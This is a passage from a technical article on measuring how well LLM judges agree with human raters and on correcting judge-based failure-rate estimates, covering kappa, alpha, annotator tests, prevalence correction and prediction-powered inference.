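| Judge B | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.66 |

A team looking for wrong refund promises would want judge A, while a guardrail that blocks replies might need judge B. A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of human and judge verdicts, shows how the two judges differ. It is usually more informative when the judge's job is to detect failures, provided the sample contains enough of them. Arize points out that 200 random replies with a 5% failure rate include only about ten failures. If a judge catches eight of those ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly range from 49% to 94%.

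Krippendorff's alpha is more useful than kappa when there are several raters, when each has read only some of the outputs, or when the ratings have an order. In its version for ordered ratings, a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 counts less than one between a 1 and a 5. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha and kappa give nearly the same value.

Both coefficients come from research on human raters, and they don't fully suit language-model judges. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that alpha assumes interchangeable raters, whereas a person's label is the standard for the judge's. The coefficients also allow for random errors, but a judge tends to repeat the same ones.

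The choice of coefficient can change how well a judge appears to agree with people. On the relevance of news summaries, one GPT-4 judge had a rank correlation of 0.53 with experts but an alpha of only 0.25. This can happen when a judge ranks the summaries in roughly the right order but scores them too high or too low. Another judge, Mistral Large 2, had an alpha of 0.49 on coherence, but it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, even though the experts' median rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. Plotting both sets of ratings reveals this mismatch, which can't be seen from the alpha alone.

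### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues also compared their 21 judges with the labels on three benchmarks. MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench and RewardBench test whether a judge picks the answer known to be better. The table gives each judge's raw agreement, kappa and rank by kappa.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
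|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 (1st) | 96.4%, 0.841 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 (2nd) | 95.6%, 0.875 (1st) | 94.3%, 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 (5th) | 66.4%, 0.283 (20th) | 89.2%, 0.769 (17th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2%, 0.435 (15th) | 83.1%, 0.653 (7th) | 93.7%, 0.873 (6th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.430 (17th) | 86.8%, 0.715 (5th) | 92.0%, 0.834 (10th) |

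Llama ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and MiniMax ranked 12 places higher. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because the 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.376 to 0.511, and judges with adjacent ranks are less than 0.01 apart on average. On JudgeBench, the range is 0.271 to 0.875.

Llama's fall is too large to dismiss in that way. It matched people's preferences almost as often as Gemini did, but it picked the correct answer in only two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would get half right. A company that chose Llama for its MT-Bench score and then used it to check facts or calculations would be relying on a skill that MT-Bench barely tests. The experiment may understate what some of these models can do, because it restricted their built-in reasoning.

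Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge in the top three on every benchmark. The paper's text also places Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on all of them, but its rankings put Opus fourth on RewardBench.

### How much of the gap is chance

The paper's main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Gemini's raw agreement is 84.9% and its reported kappa is 0.511. If there were two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and Gemini's kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.70. With three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), its kappa would be 0.77.

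The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The paper doesn't say outright whether kappa includes those comparisons, but it describes a three-way choice with a chance baseline of about one third, which implies that it does. On that reading, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons:

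pₒ = 0.511 × (1 − ⅓) + ⅓ ≈ 0.67

Including ties lowers agreement from about 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance agreement lowers it by a similar amount, to 51%.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers some support. It tested GPT-4o on 120 MT-Bench comparisons with three possible labels, and GPT-4o matched the majority of experts 68% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4o in Norman and colleagues' results gives 63%.

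Ties in the human labels can't fully explain the gap between agreement and kappa, though. Every JudgeBench pair has a correct answer, yet Gemini's kappa there is 0.841 with 96.4% agreement. With two balanced classes, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.93. The judge may sometimes have answered "tie", with those answers included only in the kappa calculation, but the paper doesn't establish this.

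About half of the 34-point difference from the familiar 85% figure is probably real disagreement over which answers are equally good. The 85% figure leaves those cases out, so luck doesn't explain the whole difference.

### One judge and two panels of people

A judge's measured agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with, as well as on which coefficient is used. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, score 1,600 news summaries, then compared those scores with ratings from two panels. One panel had three experts and the other had five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Both panels rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The summaries come from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 articles.

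| Correlation | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

On average, the judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings but 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A paper could therefore make the same judge look fairly good or useless by reporting only one of these correlations.

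The judge's ability doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Researchers usually check labels by measuring annotator reliability, or how consistently a panel's members rate the same items. Both panels were consistent on coherence, with a reliability of 0.79 for the experts' average rating and 0.83 for the crowdworkers', where 1 is perfect. A common correction for noisy labels divides a correlation by the square root of this reliability, which would raise the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. But the correction assumes that the panel measured the right quality with some noise, and the crowdworkers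 consistently measured a different one.

To find out what the raters were responding to, Narayanan split the variation in ratings by source. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, perhaps the article's subject. Even if such ratings are consistent, they can't show which system writes better summaries. The shop would have the same problem if its reviewers rated how reasonable each customer's request was instead of whether the reply was correct.

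Narayanan ruled out two other explanations, summary length and a tendency to score every quality by one overall impression. The study still doesn't show why the panels differ or which is right. Both received the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers, so some of the experts' consistency came from the procedure.

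These results come from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and a gap this large may be unusual. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate judges and found that only SummEval allowed the comparison on individual items. Most of the others have a single pool of raters, merge the labels or don't have different pools rate the same items. Earlier research on machine translation found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently, and that some automatic metrics tracked the professionals better. The problem is therefore probably not confined to SummEval, but nobody has measured how common it is.

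### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. The highest expected correlation between a judge's ratings and a panel's average rating is the square root of the panel's reliability. For SummEval's experts on coherence, that limit is √0.79 ≈ 0.89. The judge's correlation of 0.57 is far below it.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose several reviewers each give the right pass/fail verdict 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with each of them 77% of the time. Arize therefore treats human agreement as a baseline and not as a hard limit. It recommends comparing the judge with each person separately, since a single alpha for a panel that includes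 the judge measures agreement across the whole group, including between the people.

Reaching the human baseline can also mean very little. Elangovan and colleagues used 10,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They compared how well the people agreed with one another to how well Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, agreed with the majority.

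| Items | Share of the set | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, the judge looks slightly better than a person. But on the items where all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time. The overall figure hides these probable errors because people agree so little on the contested items that almost any judge compares well on them. Elangovan and colleagues showed this with a simulated judge that chose labels at random. When two people split between pass and fail, a random verdict always agrees with one of them, which is more agreement than the two people have with each other.

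Selecting unanimous items guarantees perfect agreement among those five people, which partly explains the gap between 1.00 and 0.83. The fair comparison for the judge would be a sixth person, who would presumably disagree with the five now and then. The 11% is still useful to know, and a team that collects several labels per output can calculate the same figure for its own judge by analyzing unanimous cases separately.

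### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. The shop's rubric doesn't cover "You have about a month", for example, so a reviewer may find both PASS and FAIL defensible but still have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy.

Forcing raters to choose one verdict can understate or overstate their agreement. If the reviewer and the judge both find either verdict reasonable, but one picks PASS and the other FAIL, the team records a disagreement that doesn't exist. If both pick PASS, the team records full agreement, even if the judge would also have accepted FAIL and the reviewer would not. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking each rater for a "response set" of every verdict they consider reasonable.

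They tested this on 11 rating tasks with commercial judges, asking each judge for both a single choice and a response set of every answer it would accept. The judges resolved borderline cases very differently. In one fluency task, judges that had chosen "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers then picked the judge that agreed best with people and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many had a certain property. When they measured agreement using single choices, they sometimes picked a judge that did about 30% worse at the job than the one they picked using response sets.

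In the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet more accurately estimated the share of summaries that were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets under a range of assumptions. The experiment therefore shows how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how often it does with real raters. They first recommend removing the ambiguity by telling raters how to resolve such cases or giving them a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well in the experiment as having response sets for every item.

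### Reviewers whose standards change

Reviewers may also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar et al. (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, while developing a tool that helps people write evaluators. Grading outputs helps people work out the criteria they need for grading. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

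When a reviewer's standard drifts, the labels reflect two different standards. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 replies, 20 of which give an approximate refund period. The reviewer passes the first ten of these, then sees how often customers misunderstand them and fails the next ten. A judge that applies the final standard perfectly will fail all 20, and the team will record the first ten as false alarms.

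Arize recommends settling the criteria using 30 to 50 outputs with several human labels each, then fixing the rubric before labelling the final test set. This prevents most drift within a test but not between tests, because a new version of the assistant may make mistakes that the reviewers have never seen and the rubric doesn't cover.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappas and correlations measure agreement but don't establish how much is enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer a narrower yes-or-no question, whether the judge can replace one of the people. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 outputs.

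1. Set one person aside. For each output, measure how closely that person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how closely the judge's label matches them.
2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share to reflect the extra cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
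4. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this with each person set aside, and apply a correction for running several tests.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, three of the shop's staff label 100 replies, and the team compares the judge with one of them, the refunds manager, by how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 12 replies, the manager does on 15, and the two do equally well on 73. The judge therefore does at least as well as the manager on 85% of replies, and the manager does at least as well as the judge on 88%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 68%, and it clearly does (p < 0.001). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 78%, and 100 replies are too few to be sure that it does (p ≈ 0.09).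 The judge is slightly worse than the manager, so whether it passes depends on how much quality the shop will give up to save money.

When failures are rare, the basic test can also approve a judge that misses all of them. Suppose the three people agree on all 100 replies and find five failures, while the judge passes everything. The judge ties with each person on 95 replies and loses on five, so its share is 95% against 100%. With an allowance of 0.1, that is enough to beat all three people. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for imbalanced labels, which a company looking for rare failures would need.

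They tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, while nearly all of them passed on some simpler tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval. Results also varied within a task. On a set of skin lesion images, every model tested passed on aspects of colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge that passes on one criterion therefore still needs to be tested on others.

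To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging each judge's share from step 2 over all the annotators. The average is the chance that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, and it doesn't depend on the allowance. Like every measure here, it is affected by who the annotators are. Weak or careless annotators are easier to beat, so the researchers ask anyone who uses the test to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

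### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

A judge and a panel can agree about quality overall and still struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for this in SummEval with 17 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters. They used a relative of the item response model that Choi and colleagues applied to changes in prompts. For each pair of neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, it predicts:

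log [P(score = c + 1) ÷ P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ is how hard it is to move from score c to the next. Cong and colleagues fitted the model to people's and judges' ratings separately, then measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions. If a group's ratings of a summary's coherence are far from the predictions, which already account for strict raters and demanding criteria, that item counts as hard for the group.

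The human raters' and model judges' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. The correlation for quality is low partly because the human group combined SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, whose ratings Narayanan found to be almost unrelated to each other. When Cong and colleagues kept only the experts and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

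The mismatch was largest on factual consistency and coherence. Factual consistency was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%. One plausible reason is that checking facts means comparing each claim with the article, while coherence leaves more room for people to apply different standards.

An item can look easy in this sense even when the judges are wrong, because judges that all make the same mistake agree with one another. Three experts also give a very noisy estimate of how hard any one item is, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if people and judges had trouble with the same items. Larger judges might behave differently.

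In 23% of cases, the item was easy for people but hard for the judges, which counts against the common assumption that a judge will handle the cases people find obvious. These are the best cases to send to a reviewer, who can probably settle them quickly. Cong and colleagues tried to predict them from simple features of the text, such as its length and how many digits it contained. Their AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, so a team that relied on such a filter would miss many of them.

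## Estimating the true failure rate from judge scores

The share of outputs a judge flags is usually a biased estimate of the share that are failures. In the earlier example of 100,000 daily answers, the judge flagged 5.85% when only 1% were failures, because its false alarms far outnumbered the failures it missed. A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true failure rate from the flagged rate.

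Call the true failure rate θ. The flags come from failures that the judge catches and acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the standard correction:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. That paper treats a correct answer as the thing to detect, so its sensitivity is the specificity here, and vice versa.

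This judge's raw rate overstates the true failure rate when fewer than a third of outputs are failures and understates it when more are. It also makes changes harder to notice. If failures doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 5.85% to 6.7%, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

### Why rare failures demand precise specificity

The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. Here is the same 5.85% with slightly different values for specificity:

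| Specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

At 94% specificity, the estimated failure rate is negative, which is impossible. The judge would flag 6% of outputs even if all of them were acceptable, and it actually flagged fewer than that. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. With 99,000 acceptable answers and 1,000 failures, a one-point change in specificity changes 990 verdicts, compared with 10 for the same change in sensitivity.

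A team has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labelled and the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly θ ± 1.96 × √V, where:

V = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/b] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *f* is the fraction of the *n* judged outputs that the judge flags, *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The calibration set contains *a* acceptable outputs and *b* failures.

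Suppose the shop's staff label 500 acceptable replies and 100 failures, and the judge classifies 95% of the acceptable replies and 90% of the failures correctly. The estimated failure rate is still 1%, but the interval runs from 0% to about 3.2%. More than 99% of V comes from the specificity term, so judging another million replies or labelling more failures would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, such as ten outputs of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For the shop, nearly all of them should go to acceptable replies.

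In simulations with 200 calibration labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did. But the corrected intervals can be wide. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, their average width for a model's win rate was 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

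A release gate needs a yes-or-no decision. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the highest acceptable failure rate into the share of replies the judge would flag at that rate, then lower that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the shop will release a version only if it fails less than 2% of the time. At exactly 2%, the judge would flag 6.7% of replies. With the 600 labels above, the threshold must drop to about 5.1% to keep the risk of approving a bad version to 5%.

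The judge flagged 5.85%, so the gate blocks the version even though the best estimate of its failure rate is 1%. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 6.6% and the version would go live. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "Oracle Gap", and every practical method they tested showed this loss.

When labels are very scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) first uses the labels to calculate a plausible range for each rate, then estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together within those ranges. This introduces some bias but reduces random error. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating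 separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

### An audit that sampled by verdict

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data-analysis sessions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare each answer with a reference. Three people then graded 450 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The paper describes the sample as 225 passes and 225 rejections, but its results table adds up to 229 and 221. The difference is too small to change the rounded results below.

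People rejected 22 of the answers that the judge had passed and accepted nine that it had rejected. About 90% of its passes were therefore right, and about 4% of its rejections should have been passes. If the judge passes 80% of all outputs, the corrected pass rate is:

(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.04) ≈ 73%

The 95% interval is about 70% to 76%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passed outputs, so a team with time to label more outputs should mostly label those.

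One might also try to read the judge's sensitivity straight from the audit. It contained 234 real failures, and the judge had rejected 212 of them, which seems to give 91%. But the audit picked outputs by verdict. Rejections made up about half of the sample and would make up only a fifth of the outputs in this example. Weighting the audit to match 1,000 outputs gives:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
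|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 77 | 192 | 269 |
| Acceptable | 723 | 8 | 731 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 192 of 269 failures, so its sensitivity is 71%. If it passed 95% of outputs, and its passes and rejections were each wrong as often as they are now, its sensitivity would be 34%. The audit measures how often each verdict is right, but sensitivity also depends on what share of outputs receives each verdict.

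### Taking a calibration set to a new model

The 73% also assumes that the audited answers came from the same mix of outputs as the 80%. In the benchmark, the judge's scores for the five agents averaged only about 41%. If the judge passed 80% of a better agent's answers, applying the audit directly would assume that 10% of those passes were still wrong, even though a better agent produces fewer failures for the judge to miss.

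A team could instead assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Weighting the audit to a 41% pass rate gives values of about 93% and 94%, and the correction formula then estimates the new agent's true pass rate at 84%. The two assumptions therefore lead to estimates 11 points apart from the same audit and the same 80% pass rate from the judge. Lee and colleagues favour the second assumption because the judge and its prompt haven't changed. They show that the correction remains unbiased when only the failure rate shifts.

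The judge's error rates may also shift. For example, a new model could make subtler mistakes that the same judge misses more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this using Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags acceptable outputs at the same rate as failures has a J of 0. Because the formula divides by J, any calibration error affects the estimate more when the judge is weak.

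Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set confidently ranked the better model as worse. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was less accurate than the raw scores.

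Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. The interval for the difference must include zero before the models can share labels, but that doesn't prove sharing is safe. The shop should therefore label some replies from both the old and new assistants before comparing them, which reduces the saving from a shared set.

### Prediction-powered inference

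Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Count each failure as 1 and each acceptable output as 0:

estimate = mean judge score on many outputs + mean (human score − judge score) on a few

Suppose staff read 1,000 random replies and find 11 failures, while the judge flags 59 of the same replies. The mean difference is (11 − 59) ÷ 1,000, or −4.8 percentage points. Adding that to the judge's overall flag rate of 5.85% gives an estimated true failure rate of 1.05%.

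But the staff's labels alone already gave 1.1%, and the judge may have added more noise than information. A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and decides how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

estimate = mean human score + λ × (mean judge score on many outputs − mean judge score on the labelled ones)

If the judge flags more of the labelled replies than of replies in general, the labelled sample probably has more failures than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate slightly. When λ is 0, the formula ignores the judge. For the shop's judge at a 1% failure rate, the best λ is only about 0.15.

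Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula, and that for pass/fail verdicts the tuned version makes the best possible use of the labels. Their variance formulas give the number of random human labels the shop would need, using the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and assuming that it has already graded an unlimited number of replies:

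| Method | 1% failure rate, to within 0.5 points | 30% failure rate, to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 10,200 | 130 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7,400 | 100 |
| Human labels alone | 1,500 | 320 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 1,300 | 90 |

When 30% of replies fail, using the judge with any of these methods cuts the number of labels needed by more than half. When 1% fail, the correction formula needs almost seven times as many labels as reading random replies and counting the failures. In that case, the judge is nearly useless for estimating the failure rate, though it can still be very useful for finding failures, as in the earlier example.

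Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time even in the best case, where half of the outputs are failures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

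### The limit on label savings

The tuned version can't do worse than human labels alone if λ is chosen well, but there is a limit to how much better it can do. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Grading more outputs with the same judge can't get past this limit. At a 1% failure rate, the shop's judge has a ρ² of about 0.13, so 100 labels become worth about 115.

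Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the outputs of the model it grades are acceptable, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels a team needs.

This problem affects almost any product with rare failures, not only people testing the newest models. The shop's assistant is right 99% of the time, so a judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time to avoid the limit, and the shop's judge is right 95% of the time.

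The proof makes several assumptions:

- The human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The team chooses which outputs to label at random.
- The estimate has to be unbiased.
- The method uses only the verdicts and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

Relaxing some of these assumptions helps a little. If the judge returns a probability instead of a verdict, fewer labels are needed, but Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference. Grouping outputs before sampling can also help, though in their tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same grouping without a judge.

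The most important way to raise the limit is to use a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. This is plausible when checking a response is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has the return policy in its prompt and the assistant has to find it.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings with real models. On MT-Bench and the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models are old now, but the limit is mathematical and doesn't depend on how capable they are.

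High agreement with people does not guarantee accurate scores or useful savings. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a model's score by up to 15 points. With such a judge, the raw scores are certain to rank two models correctly only if the models differ by more than 30 points.

### When judges accept too many bad outputs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and extending the labels from one model to the other five took about 200 hours. Around 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, meaning it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

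Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper calls this form of leniency agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16.2%). More than a quarter of the invalid items were not caught by any judge.

Some judges are too lenient, but MagicSchool's raised far too many false alarms, so a team can't assume which way its own judge errs. Leniency also makes the flagged rate hard to correct. A judge with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity has a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of only 0.21. The correction formula divides by J, so it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by nearly five.

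Jain and colleagues compared several ways to estimate what share of each model's feedback is valid. They measured error as the gap between the estimated share and the share calculated from human labels.

| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after the repairs | 2.8 |
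| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 |

Voting by itself helped little. The larger drop, from 14.8 to 4.8 points, came from recovering verdicts that the program couldn't match to the feedback, often because a judge had miscopied the feedback or line number. The veto rule, which marks feedback as invalid if at least four judges reject it, worked almost as well without the recovered verdicts. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the same human labels they tested it on.

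Even with the veto, the judges caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. The estimate was still close to the true rate because their false alarms roughly offset the failures they missed. At the average rates, the veto would flag about 6.5% of the feedback, compared with the 7.5% that was actually invalid, but only about a third of those flags would be correct. A team could use the veto to estimate a model's quality, but not to remove bad feedback.

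The regression extends the correction formula to many judges and models. For each pair of judge and model, it predicts how often the judge will accept the model's feedback, given the model's true rate of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates. It finds the values that best fit all 196 observed acceptance rates while keeping them close to the known human results. Without human labels, its error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best voting method, and labels for more models improved it further.

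The 1.2 isn't quite comparable with the 2.8, because 1.2 is the average error over six tests, each using five models for calibration and one for testing, while 2.8 is the worst error among six models. The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test but held well enough here, on one task with models from 2025 and earlier.

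### Choosing which verdicts people should check

Correcting an average doesn't fix any individual verdict. The shop may know that about 1% of replies are failures and still not know which flags to believe. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how risky each verdict from a panel of judges is, without using human labels. Their method combines three warning signs:

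- **Uncertainty:** the panel's combined probability is close to 50%.
- **Mismatch:** a judge's probability differs from what the other judges' answers predict, or is itself uncertain.
- **Sensitivity:** the verdict depends on conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the rubric.

The method converts each sign into a percentile, u, c and s, by comparing it with a reference set of unlabelled outputs. It then combines them:

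risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

A verdict at the 90th percentile for uncertainty, the 50th for mismatch and the 20th for sensitivity has a risk score of 0.66. The score only ranks verdicts, so 0.66 doesn't mean the verdict has a 66% chance of being wrong.

Ba and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks and compared the panel's overall error rate with its error rate on the half of the verdicts that looked safest:

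| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² (mixed questions) | 21.0% | 16.0% |

On MMLU, the riskier half contained about 86% of the panel's mistakes. If people reviewed that half and were always right, the overall error rate would fall from 23% to about 3%. On Chatbot Arena, the same amount of reviewing would leave an error rate of almost 10%. The LLMEval² result is very uncertain because each test used only 40 items.

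A simpler score might do nearly as well. Ba and colleagues also ranked verdicts using four existing measures of uncertainty. Their own method outperformed the best of these on every benchmark, but only by 0.004 to 0.029 in AUROC. Their method also requires several judges that return probabilities, and repeated runs if the team wants to measure sensitivity.

The judges may also all be confidently wrong. The method caught more of these cases than the alternatives did, but it has no outside source of truth. The invalid feedback that all 14 judges accepted in *Beyond Consensus* would be hard to find without one. The shop should therefore also have people check some verdicts that look safe.

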